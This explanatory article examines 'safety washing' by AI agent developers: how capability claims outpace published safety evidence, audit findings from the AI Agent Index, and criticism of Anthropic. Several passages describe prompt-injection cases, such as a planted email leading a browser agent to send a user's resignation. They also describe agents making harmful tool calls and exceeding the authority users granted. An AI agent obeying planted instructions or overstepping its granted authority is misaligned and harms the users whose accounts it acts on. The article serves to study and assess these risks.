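# Safety Washing and Asymmetric Disclosure by AI Agent Developers

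## AI agents and what their developers publish about them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as browsing, editing files or making purchases, with limited human input. Companies sell agents that research a market, answer customers or fill in online orders. They advertise these abilities widely but publish much less evidence that the agents are safe. Some researchers call this imbalance a weak form of safety washing, which roughly means giving the public an impression of safety that practice or evidence does not support.

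Researchers disagree about what separates an agent from an ordinary chatbot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent products without trying to settle this. To be included, a product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps (in practice, by making at least three tool calls on its own), change something outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded tasks of different kinds. The products that qualified were chat assistants with tools, browser agents, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

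### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with software called scaffolding (some researchers say "harness"). The scaffolding gives the model a list of tools and describes each tool's purpose and required inputs. The model responds to a request with either a written answer or a structured call to one tool, such as a flight search with specific dates and an airport. The scaffolding runs the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The developer also uses the scaffolding to set what the model retains from earlier steps or sessions (its memory) and which accounts and files the tools can reach (its permissions).

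Any of these parts can cause harm that a test of the bare model would miss. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. The tool versions of the requests named the tools, so wording may explain part of the gap. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used identical requests with and without tools. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. The main cause was the machine-readable format of the tool descriptions. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions as plain text, much of the model's internal separation between harmful and harmless requests came back.

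Memory adds a problem because the text the model reads grows as the agent works. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, attributes weakened refusals partly to this growth. The original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, and showing it to the model again before the final answer partly restored refusals. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) attributes harm to actions that use more authority than the user granted. The same tool call to delete a customer's account is routine when an administrator requested it but harmful when the instruction came from a stranger's email.

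The effect of scaffolding on model safety varies a great deal. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 plainly worded harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first alone and then inside five scientific agents. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests in at least one of three tries; inside an agent called DrugAgent, the figure was 72%. But DrugAgent made no difference to the newer GPT-6-Luna on the same requests, and another agent, STELLA, did not increase harmful answers from any of the four models. When an attacking program kept rewording the requests in light of earlier replies, it succeeded more often against all four models inside either DrugAgent or STELLA than against the models alone.

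*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models in three kinds of scaffolding for bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal. Two kinds barely changed the average score. The third, which splits a question among several calls to the model and often drops the multiple-choice options, lowered it by 7.3 percentage points. These tests grade answers, not actions, so they don't contradict the tool-call results. The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same flattery questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by nearly 17 points and raised Llama 4's by nearly 19. A model's good score therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent built on it will score well, but nobody can assume that the agent will do worse either. Someone has to test the whole agent with its tools and permissions, which is what "agent-specific evaluation" means.

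### Autonomy levels

Agents also differ in how much they leave to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, each named after the user's role. Here is how an agent at each level might handle a request to book a flight to Lisbon.

| Level | User's role | Booking the flight |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user searches and chooses. The agent helps when called on, for instance by comparing two fares. |
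| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent draw up a plan and split the work. The agent collects fares while the user checks dates, and the user can take over at any moment. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent runs the search and asks about preferences, such as a stopover against a higher fare. The user steers by message and may have no way to take over directly. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent picks the flight and fills in the booking. It turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a go-ahead to pay. |
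| L5 | Observer | The agent picks the flight and pays. The user can read a log and switch the agent off. |

The same model with the same tools could operate at every level, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. The choice affects when a user can catch a mistake such as a wrong date. At L1 the user sees it before anything happens, but at L5 they may not notice until the bill arrives. L4 seems safer than L5 provided users read what they approve, but Feng and colleagues worry about people who click yes out of habit.

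Other scales exist, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets several side by side, but this one has found practical use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build agents in-house, adopts it and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. Staufer and colleagues also used it to place most chat assistants at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 or L5.

Prompt injection, an attack in which an agent treats text that it reads, for example on a web page, as an instruction, makes high autonomy riskier still. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a planted email caused a browser agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains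 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that models are vulnerable because they process instructions and data as one stream of text. The possible damage therefore depends on what the agent's tools can do.

### Claims, policies and evidence

Developers publish many kinds of documents about their agents, and a buyer can sort them by what each lets an outsider check. Claims describe what the product can do. Policies describe what the company intends to do about risk. Safety evidence records what happened when someone tested or audited the agent, or when it went wrong in use.

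The product page is the simplest kind of capability claim. It describes the tasks the agent is meant to do, but seldom how often the agent fails at them. A capability benchmark scores the agent on a fixed set of tasks. OSWorld, for example, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications. A good score is evidence of capability but not of safety, because it reflects whether the agent finished the tasks and not what else it did along the way. The score also doesn't show how autonomously the agent operates, since a developer can make a high-scoring agent ask permission before every step.

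The most important policy is the safety framework, a company-wide document on how the developer intends to assess and manage risk. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Outsiders can hold a company to its framework, but the framework may not address the risks that worry a buyer. Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and the company could comply with it fully without learning whether a browser agent ever pays the wrong airline.

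A bug bounty, under which a company pays outsiders who report security flaws, is also a policy. It is useful, but unless the company publishes the findings, a buyer can't tell how many flaws people found or how quickly engineers fixed them. Even when the company does publish them, a short list may only mean that few people looked.

For SOC 2, a common compliance certificate, an outside auditor examines a company's controls over matters such as the security of customer data. The audit provides evidence about the company's data handling, but the auditor can complete it without testing how the agent responds to a hostile web page. A certificate is therefore little more useful than a policy as evidence of whether the agent causes harm. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms tend to define safety through this sort of compliance. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, listed SOC 2 and a penetration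 test (a simulated break-in) by an outside firm, but the public documents gave neither the method nor the results of that test.

Developers most often publish safety evidence in a system card, a report on the tests, risks and safeguards of one released model or product. Most cards cover a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, on matters from weapons knowledge to election misinformation. Most of those pages describe the model alone, which is only one component of an agent that another company builds on it. For one chapter, Anthropic gave the model the tools of Claude Code, its programming agent, and made each of 61 malicious requests ten times. The model refused 89% of the time. Another developer's tools and instructions could raise or lower that rate.

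An agent system card describes an agent's model, tools, permissions and safeguards together. OpenAI published one for ChatGPT Agent, but few developers have done the same. Anthropic's browser tests show why it matters to cover these together. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 scenarios when the safeguards in Anthropic's own products were on. Without those safeguards, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 0.93% on Sonnet 5. A buyer who saw only the first result would not know how well an agent that another company had built on Opus 5 resists attacks. Even a good card soon goes out of date. Lee and colleagues want developers to repeat safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, the tools or the coordinating software changes.

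Developers mostly run these tests themselves, as Anthropic acknowledges in its card. In third-party testing, an organisation other than the developer evaluates the model, though the developer may still decide what the testers can see. Anthropic also measured Opus 5 on a prompt injection benchmark that it had built with the security firm Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes and other developers. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Anthropic ran this benchmark itself, though outsiders had helped to build it. The card also reports fully third-party testing, in which the UK AI Security Institute ran its own trials of the model's hacking skills.

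Incident reports cover what happened outside the test suite. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that limited internal use of a model for long tasks had exposed failures that pre-release tests missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Such reports can also lead a developer to revise its published risk ratings. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low and cited recent incident disclosures. But readers can't calculate a failure rate from a few incidents without knowing how many sessions went well and how many failures the company overlooked or kept private. A developer that reports its incidents can easily look worse than one that reports none.

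Some publications mix the categories. In its post on the Atlas browser, OpenAI describes an automated attacker that it trained to find prompt injections, shows one attack that worked, and concedes that the problem will probably never be fully solved. This disclosure is candid and provides evidence that such attacks can succeed. The post also announces a security update but gives no attack success rate from before or after it, so readers cannot verify the improvement.

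### An invented browser agent

Suppose a company sells a browser agent called Porter, which works at L4. It books travel by itself but asks before it pays. The company advertises trips "booked while you sleep", and Porter completes 71% of the tasks on a public benchmark. The company has a 20-page safety framework and a SOC 2 report. It rents the underlying model from a large laboratory that publishes a thorough system card for the model, but nobody has published a safety test of Porter itself.

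An office manager is considering giving Porter, an AI agent, access to her company's travel inbox and a payment card. She knows that Porter can handle most tasks like those in the benchmark and that, in its maker's tests, the model does well at refusing harmful requests. She also knows that Porter's developer has committed in writing to some process for managing risk and that an auditor has looked at the developer's data controls.

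She doesn't know what happens in the other 29% of tasks, where Porter might stop and ask for help or might book the wrong week. She can't tell how often a planted sentence in a hotel's email would redirect it, or whether it asks for approval before every payment, including a change fee on an existing booking. The model's card doesn't have this information, because the laboratory that wrote it never tested Porter's tools and permissions. None of this shows that Porter is unsafe. The public documents would look the same whether its developer ran a careful injection test and kept the results private or never ran one.

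## What safety washing means

A buyer who reads about Porter, the invented travel agent, might suspect its developer of safety washing because the company has published a safety framework but no safety test of the product. Whether that suspicion is fair depends partly on what happened inside the company and partly on what the term means. People have used it to mean misleading the public about safety, presenting a more capable model as a safer one, or publishing principles without results.

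### Where the term comes from

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to save the environment. The hotels often did little else to cut waste, and reusing towels saved them laundry costs. People now apply the word to any company that advertises itself as greener than it is, though the term has no agreed definition. A common rule of thumb is to ask whether the company spends much more on advertising its environmental record than on improving it.

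When technology companies began to publish ethical principles for AI in the late 2010s, critics adapted the word "greenwashing". In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Luciano Floridi described "ethics bluewashing", in which a company makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures to seem more ethical than it is. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), by the legal scholar Elettra Bietti, warns of the opposite mistake: critics who see companies use ethics as cover may start to treat all talk of ethics as worthless, and so lose a tool for judging what companies do. Similarly, if critics dismiss every system card as publicity, a developer gains little by publishing one.

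In *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Adam Scholl (2022) applied the idea to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Scholl began with a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which by his account spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. He expected that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would present their projects as better for alignment than they were. He thought a memorable word would help others notice.

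Scholl's one example from AI was, in effect, an agent developer. The new company planned to train models to use every API in the world (an API is an interface through which one program operates another), and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As he understood the argument, the work would help with alignment because it involved collecting feedback about what people want. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but admitted that he knew only what the company had written on its website.

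Scholl thought that towel signs probably do a little good and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. He does not seem to have been the first to use the term. A commenter under the post remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018. Scholl had searched for earlier uses and found few, and the commenter supposed that most of those conversations were on Twitter and perhaps Slack.

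In *Beware safety-washing* (2023), Lizka Vaintrob defines safety washing more fully as leading people to believe, wrongly, that a company's products or actions are safe or that it treats safety as a high priority. These two beliefs call for different evidence. A test can show whether Porter obeys planted instructions, but learning whether its developer prioritizes safety requires looking at budgets, staffing, and what happens when an engineer wants to delay a launch. Vaintrob's examples mostly concern priorities. A company might set up a safety team and feature it in the press but give it little power, or it might choose whichever idea of safety suits its business.

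Vaintrob also listed harms of safety washing. People may misjudge a harmful company and take jobs there or invest in it. The public may feel secure and prepare less. A company that can win customers' approval with a label also has less reason to pay for the work the label describes.

### Newer meanings

In a paper also called *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) use the term for capability improvements misrepresented as safety advances. They found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, which makes such misrepresentation easy. For instance, a model that knows more will state fewer falsehoods, and its developer could report the change as safety work. Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety research as a set of goals that researchers can empirically separate from general improvement. Confusing the two could be harmful with agents, because an agent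 that completes more bookings probably makes fewer accidental mistakes but may also carry out an attacker's instructions more competently.

An evaluation can also overstate safety when capability hasn't changed, for example because the test was too easy. A developer can then report the results accurately and still mislead readers.

The meaning most relevant to agent developers comes from Staufer and colleagues, who compiled the AI Agent Index. They describe "a weaker form" of safety washing, in which safety and ethics frameworks stay general and developers selectively disclose the evidence outsiders need to assess risk. It is weaker than Vaintrob's version because a company only has to promise more than it lets readers check, and nobody has to show that its product is dangerous or that it neglects safety.

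AI washing is a different accusation, that a company exaggerates how much AI its product uses or how much the AI does. Critics accused Coca-Cola of it over a drink that the company described as "co-created with human and artificial intelligence", and in 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers for misleading statements about their use of AI. More recently, critics have applied the term to employers who blame layoffs on AI. If Porter's developer secretly used clerks to make the bookings, that would be AI washing, but customers' payment cards might be no less safe. Exaggerating a product's abilities still widens the gap between capability claims and safety evidence, because the developer makes more claims without publishing more evidence.

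### Four conditions and six cases

The definitions draw on four possible conditions for safety washing:

1. The public gets an impression that a product is safe or that its developer is careful.
2. The impression goes beyond what the developer's practice or evidence supports.
3. The developer is responsible for the impression.
4. The developer intends it.

Nearly everyone who uses the term agrees that safety washing requires an unsupported impression. Vaintrob compares the impression with what the company does, while Staufer and colleagues compare it with what the company has published. The other main disagreement is over intent. Six versions of Porter's developer show how much these choices affect what counts as safety washing.

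| What Porter's developer does | Does it give an impression of safety? | Does its published evidence seem to support the impression? | Is the impression accurate? | Does the developer know better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertises what Porter can do and never mentions safety | No | – | – | – |
| Tests Porter well, fixes the faults and publishes nothing about safety | No | – | – | – |
| Publishes a safety framework but no results | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown |
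| Answers questions about Porter's safety with the underlying model's system card | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tries ten prompt injection attacks and publishes only the four that failed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Runs a flawed test, publishes all of it and sincerely calls Porter safe | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Someone who reads only the public documents can't tell which of the two silent developers does good work, or which of the last two is deceiving its customers.

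A developer is safety washing only if it adds some reassurance of its own, such as the word "trusted" beside the payment form, a row of certificate badges, or a page about its commitment to responsible AI. Neither silent developer does this, so neither is safety washing. Selling Porter is not enough, because every seller implies that its product is safe to use, and an accusation that applied to all sellers would not help a buyer tell them apart.

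Porter's slogan, trips "booked while you sleep", comes close to safety washing. It is a capability claim, but customers may take it to mean they can stop watching, and it would be fair to ask the developer for evidence that they can do so safely. A developer that stays silent about a serious danger it knows of is guilty of concealment, which may be worse than safety washing but differs from it because the developer hasn't reassured anyone.

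A developer that tests well and publishes nothing creates a large disclosure asymmetry without safety washing. In environmental debates, people use the term "greenhushing" for companies that are similarly reluctant to publish real efforts.

The developer with a framework and no results fits the weaker form of safety washing that Staufer and colleagues describe. The seriousness of the charge depends on how the developer uses the framework. On a policy page, the framework describes what the company intends to do about risk. Calling Porter "safe under our framework" on a sales page suggests to customers that someone has already done it.

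Offering the model's system card as evidence about Porter misleads in a subtler way, because everything in the card may be true. But the laboratory never tested Porter, so the results support only a weak conclusion about it. In 2007 the consultancy TerraChoice listed true but unhelpful claims among its "sins of greenwashing", and this use of the card is close to being one. Under the condition about responsibility, the laboratory has done nothing wrong by publishing the card unless it encourages customers to use it this way. If a reseller sent out the card without the developer's knowledge, the reseller would be at fault.

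Publishing only four of ten attack results is the clearest case. The company accurately reports that Porter resisted four attacks, so the impression it gives matches the published evidence but conflicts with the six results it withheld. A definition of safety washing therefore has to compare the impression with what the developer knows as well as what it has published.

People disagree about whether a developer that is sincerely wrong is safety washing. Suppose it tested Porter against instructions hidden in web pages but never thought of those hidden in PDF invoices, which Porter obeys. Many people define greenwashing as an attempt to deceive, and by that standard this developer is innocent. Scholl's example of the earnest hotel staff suggests a looser standard, as does a *Forbes* article on ethics washing that Vaintrob summarises. The article sorts offenders by how much they are to blame: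 some are ignorant, some let good intentions slip, some spin the truth and some brazenly lie.

If safety washing requires intent, outsiders can rarely prove it, because companies seldom publish their intentions. If intent is irrelevant, an honest mistake counts as safety washing just as fraud does, and developers that publish their tests risk an accusation that silent developers avoid. A reasonable compromise is to judge developers by what they do after they learn of a fault. The claim that Porter is safe is a mistake until a researcher reports the invoice problem. If the developer then leaves the claim on its website for another six months, it becomes safety washing even if nobody meant to mislead anyone at the start, though such intent would make it worse.

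### From disclosure asymmetry to safety washing

The rule of thumb for greenwashing compares a company's environmental advertising with its environmental work. Disclosure asymmetry compares publicity about one subject, capability, with evidence about another, safety. A developer can therefore have a very large asymmetry without making a single safety claim. To get from the asymmetry to a charge of washing, a critic needs further premises:

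1. The developer publishes a lot about what its agent can do and little safety evidence.
2. It also publishes something reassuring, such as a framework or a certificate.
3. Readers take the reassurance as a sign that the agent is safe.
4. The published evidence doesn't support that belief.
5. The developer could have published better evidence or claimed less.

If all five hold, the developer is responsible for an impression of safety that its evidence does not support, which is safety washing in the weaker sense.

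The asymmetry is the easiest of these to establish, though it is smaller if one counts only measured results. Staufer and colleagues found capability benchmark scores for nine of the 30 agents they studied and internal safety results for five, so much of the imbalance must come from advertising.

A developer can be accused of safety washing only if it has offered reassurance about safety, so the companies that publish least are the hardest to accuse. A developer with no safety framework, certificate or statement of principle may have much weaker safety practices than its rivals and still avoid the charge. Accusations of safety washing are therefore an unreliable way to rank developers by danger.

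The evidence for the premise about readers comes from other markets. Vaintrob quotes a Vox article on meat and egg labels, which cites a food marketing firm's survey. It found that claims about animal welfare or "natural" production made more than half of consumers more inclined to buy. The survey suggests that reassuring claims help sell products, but it doesn't show what an office manager believes after reading a 20-page safety framework. A professional buyer may give such documents little weight.

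The published evidence may support some of a reader's beliefs but not others. For example, a framework is decent evidence that a company has thought about risk, but poor evidence that Porter will refuse a planted instruction. A critic should therefore say which belief is at issue, because otherwise the developer can fairly answer that it only claimed to have a process.

In the last premise, Staufer and colleagues go a little further than their data. "Selectively disclosed" suggests that developers hold results that they don't publish. But the index draws on public information and comments from the few developers who sent substantive ones, and "none found" means only that the researchers found nothing public. A developer that never tested its agent has no results to withhold. The argument still applies to that developer, because it could have claimed less, but the developer's fault is then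 overclaiming rather than selective disclosure. Staufer and colleagues seem aware of this, since they write only that the asymmetry "suggests" this form of washing.

Even if every premise is true, the argument supports only a conclusion about evidence. To show that the agent is dangerous or its developer careless, a critic also needs the premise that developers who can show little evidence of safety work have usually done little of it.

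### Disagreement about what safety is

A commenter under Vaintrob's post agreed that companies will safety wash, because it is always cheaper to advertise a virtue than to practise it, but feared that people would use the term as a "bludgeon" against anyone who disagreed with them about the best approach to AI safety. The commenter argued that people can measure a company's carbon emissions or look at how it treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Vaintrob had counted it as safety washing when a company talks about "safety" but means AI that is unbiased and not hateful. The commenter thought such work was relevant to safety, since anyone who wants AI to be harmless in future should presumably make it harmless now.

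Vaintrob accepted the point and said she didn't want more bludgeons, but she doubted that people know the right approach to the climate or to humane food as well as the comparison implied. If she is right, a charge of washing can make sense without a settled standard. She also distinguished three kinds of developer who might work on sexist output. The first does it partly to learn how to prevent a catastrophe later. The second thinks sexism is important in itself. The third finds catastrophic risk too hard, notices that the public worries about both problems, and does the easier work under the name of safety. She thought only the third was likely to cause confusion and harm.

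The commenter answered with another example, a researcher who has examined the arguments that AI could wipe out humanity, finds them weak, and so works on harm from existing systems. This person is making AI safer in the ordinary sense and could still be accused of safety washing. The commenter did like one of Vaintrob's suggestions, to write "existential safety" when that is what one means.

Vaintrob's reply is right about the ethics, but it depends on motives, which outsiders can't observe. The objection therefore still has force against charges about priorities, which assume a view of what a company should put first, but much less against charges about evidence. Without a theory of safe AI, a critic can still see that a model's system card contains no test of Porter, and can hold the developer to the standard in its own framework. The charge is most useful, and least likely to be a mere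 attack, when the critic names the claim and the evidence missing for it.

This disagreement appears in practice among Anthropic's critics. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, accused the company of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety". She said it had focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on the harm that today's chatbots can do, including through ordinary errors. In November 2026 a larger group of critics accused Anthropic of hastening such a catastrophe.

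### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

Anthropic is an unlikely target for a charge of safety washing based on nondisclosure. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found all eight only for Anthropic's Claude Code. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+ and led in five of six areas, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported.

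On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). They wrote that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They concluded that the company is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described a disconnect between Anthropic's branding and its attempt to build AI that improves itself.

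The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the effort. By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The signatories included safety researchers, AI ethicists and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Several have ties to the favourable assessments. Stephen Casper is a senior author of the AI Agent Index. Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jason Van Beek are the chair, chief executive and head of government affairs of the Future of Life Institute. They may not have contradicted themselves, since someone can think that a company publishes more than its rivals but still behaves recklessly.

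Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, supports the charge about investors. It concluded that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it would be better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

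Two of the four conditions are hardly in dispute, since Anthropic gives an impression of safety and is responsible for it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, stressed its "safety-first" culture at the share launch. People disagree about whether the company's practice falls short of that impression. The signatories object to what Anthropic is building and what it has stopped promising, so another system card, however thorough, wouldn't answer their objections.

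Anthropic's answers to its critics have been more general. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. In late November, a spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to start "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision.

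These answers rest largely on a comparison with the rest of the industry. The Future of Life Institute's grades support Anthropic if a safe AI company is one that takes more care than its rivals, but a C+ is a weak defence if a safe company must take enough care for the dangers that Anthropic itself describes. Mowshowitz holds that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough, and that people's verdict on Anthropic depends on what they think would be enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

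The critics are less clear about intent. Saying that a company "uses" safety branding to court investors suggests calculation. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described to the press "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which sounds more like sincere error. Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argued that Anthropic doesn't act sensibly even by its leaders' own beliefs. He also accused it of evasion. By his account, when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation.

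The signatories single out Anthropic because, they write, it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", although its rivals are racing towards the same technology. By that reasoning, a developer with a failing grade that never called itself safe would be less open to the charge than one with a C+ that did. Part of the case against Anthropic is that it ignored its own public warnings about self-improving AI, an accusation nobody could have made if it had never issued them.

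## What audits of public documents have found

Researchers check whether agent developers publish more about capability than about safety by writing a list of questions, searching each developer's public documents for answers, and counting the questions left unanswered. Staufer and colleagues did this for 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, and others have done it for the models that agents run on.

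### Building the 2025 Index

Staufer and colleagues first used the research tools of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to list significant agents, which gave them 95 candidates. They compared the list with the previous year's Index, a leaderboard at Princeton and a directory of more than 600 agents. They also consulted two experts on the Chinese market to check whether they had missed any agents there.

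To be included, a product had to have some influence as well as behave like an agent. Any one of three things counted as influence: public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer prominent in the field, for instance as a member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The product also had to be available to the public, usable without engineering skills and suited to general work. The last requirement excluded agents that only write code or only analyse legal documents. Claude Code qualified because people can use it for other work, even though Anthropic advertises it for programming. The 30 products that met all the criteria were 12 chat assistants with tools, five browser agents and 13 business platforms.

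For each product the researchers filled in 45 fields, 1,350 in all, on everything from its price to the way it identifies itself to websites. Eight of the 45 concern safety:

- guardrails against harmful actions
- sandboxing, which means running the agent in a closed environment that limits what it can reach
- the kinds of risk the developer assessed
- the results of the developer's own safety tests
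- third-party testing
- benchmark performance
- bug bounties and similar programmes
- known incidents and vulnerabilities

Seven of the paper's authors each filled in a group of fields for all 30 agents, so that one person applied the same standard to every developer. A second annotator then reviewed each entry. The annotators found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields and settled them by discussion. That number is low, but reviewers probably disagree less often with a finished entry than they would if they filled in the field themselves. The team then used GPT-5.2 to search the web for mistakes, and a person checked its suggestions.

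The researchers used only public material, such as product documentation, company websites, demonstration videos and published papers. They opened accounts where they could to look at the interface, but they didn't test how any agent behaved. They wrote "none found" when they found nothing, and "none" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist.

They counted a test of the underlying model as a test of the agent only if the developer put it in that context, and they did not count a general compliance audit as third-party testing. The entry for Porter, the invented travel agent, would list a benchmark score, a safety framework and a SOC 2 report. It would read "none found" under internal safety results and third-party testing, even though another company had published a thorough system card for Porter's underlying model.

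On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent every company a draft of its entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% replied in some form, but only four of 30 offered substantive comments, which the researchers incorporated into the final version. The response period included Christmas and New Year, so a company's failure to reply is weak evidence that it accepted its entries. The Index describes the agents as of 31 December 2025.

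### Where the gaps are

In the latest revision of the paper, 227 of the 1,350 fields are empty, including 135 of the 240 on safety. Developers usually explain what their product is for, how it works and what it costs, but information about how it was tested is missing more often than not.

The gaps vary by type of agent. Business platforms lacked 69 of 104 safety fields (66%), browser agents 24 of 40 (60%) and chat assistants 42 of 96 (44%). The difference between business platforms and browser agents is too small to rely on. A February 2026 press release from the University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives slightly different figures, with browser agents doing worst, but chat assistants do clearly better in both sets of figures.

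The total of 135 is a rough measure, because two of the eight fields don't fit the others. Benchmark performance is mostly about capability, and an empty field for incidents may just mean that nothing has gone wrong. The counts for particular items are more useful.

| What the researchers found in public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
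| A reference to a safety framework | 15 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Sandboxing or a virtual machine | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| An agent-specific system card | 4 |

Features and policies, which a company can describe without measuring anything, are near the top of the table, and test results are at the bottom. Compliance certificates aren't in the table but would rank first, since the researchers found compliance standards for all but five of the 30 agents. Developers of half the agents pointed to a safety framework, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, but the researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30.

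Outside testing is about as rare. Staufer and colleagues found no information on it for 23 agents. They name only three with documented outside testing (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent Codex) and don't explain what they found for the other four.

The AI Agent Index website counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy". Developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for four of them: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They had disclosed none for the 17 less autonomous agents in the Index, which is some evidence that developers publish more about agents that act with less supervision. But they had also disclosed none for the other nine highly autonomous agents.

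Even the figure of four is a little high, because the entry for Claude Code relies on parts of the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, that cover misuse of agents and attacks on their tools. The researchers say elsewhere in the paper that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card.

All four agents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Manus and the Chinese company Moonshot AI each had information in only one of the eight safety fields. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's had a published safety framework, and only one had any compliance standard. Two native Chinese speakers reviewed the search for safety frameworks, including those published only in Mandarin, so language alone probably doesn't explain this. The researchers add that the companies may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

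Information about incidents, by contrast, often comes from somebody other than the developer. The researchers found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents. One was Claude Code, the best documented of all, whose entry cites a cyber espionage campaign in which attackers used it. But outsiders can only report what they recognise. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented default of telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Six agents present themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, and only seven publish the stable technical details a website needs to identify them. If Porter mishandled a small hotel's bookings, the hotel might therefore blame a careless guest.

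### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

Staufer and colleagues describe three agents at length, one of each type. They chose the agents based on public interest and avoided picking two from the same company, so the three are prominent but not necessarily typical.

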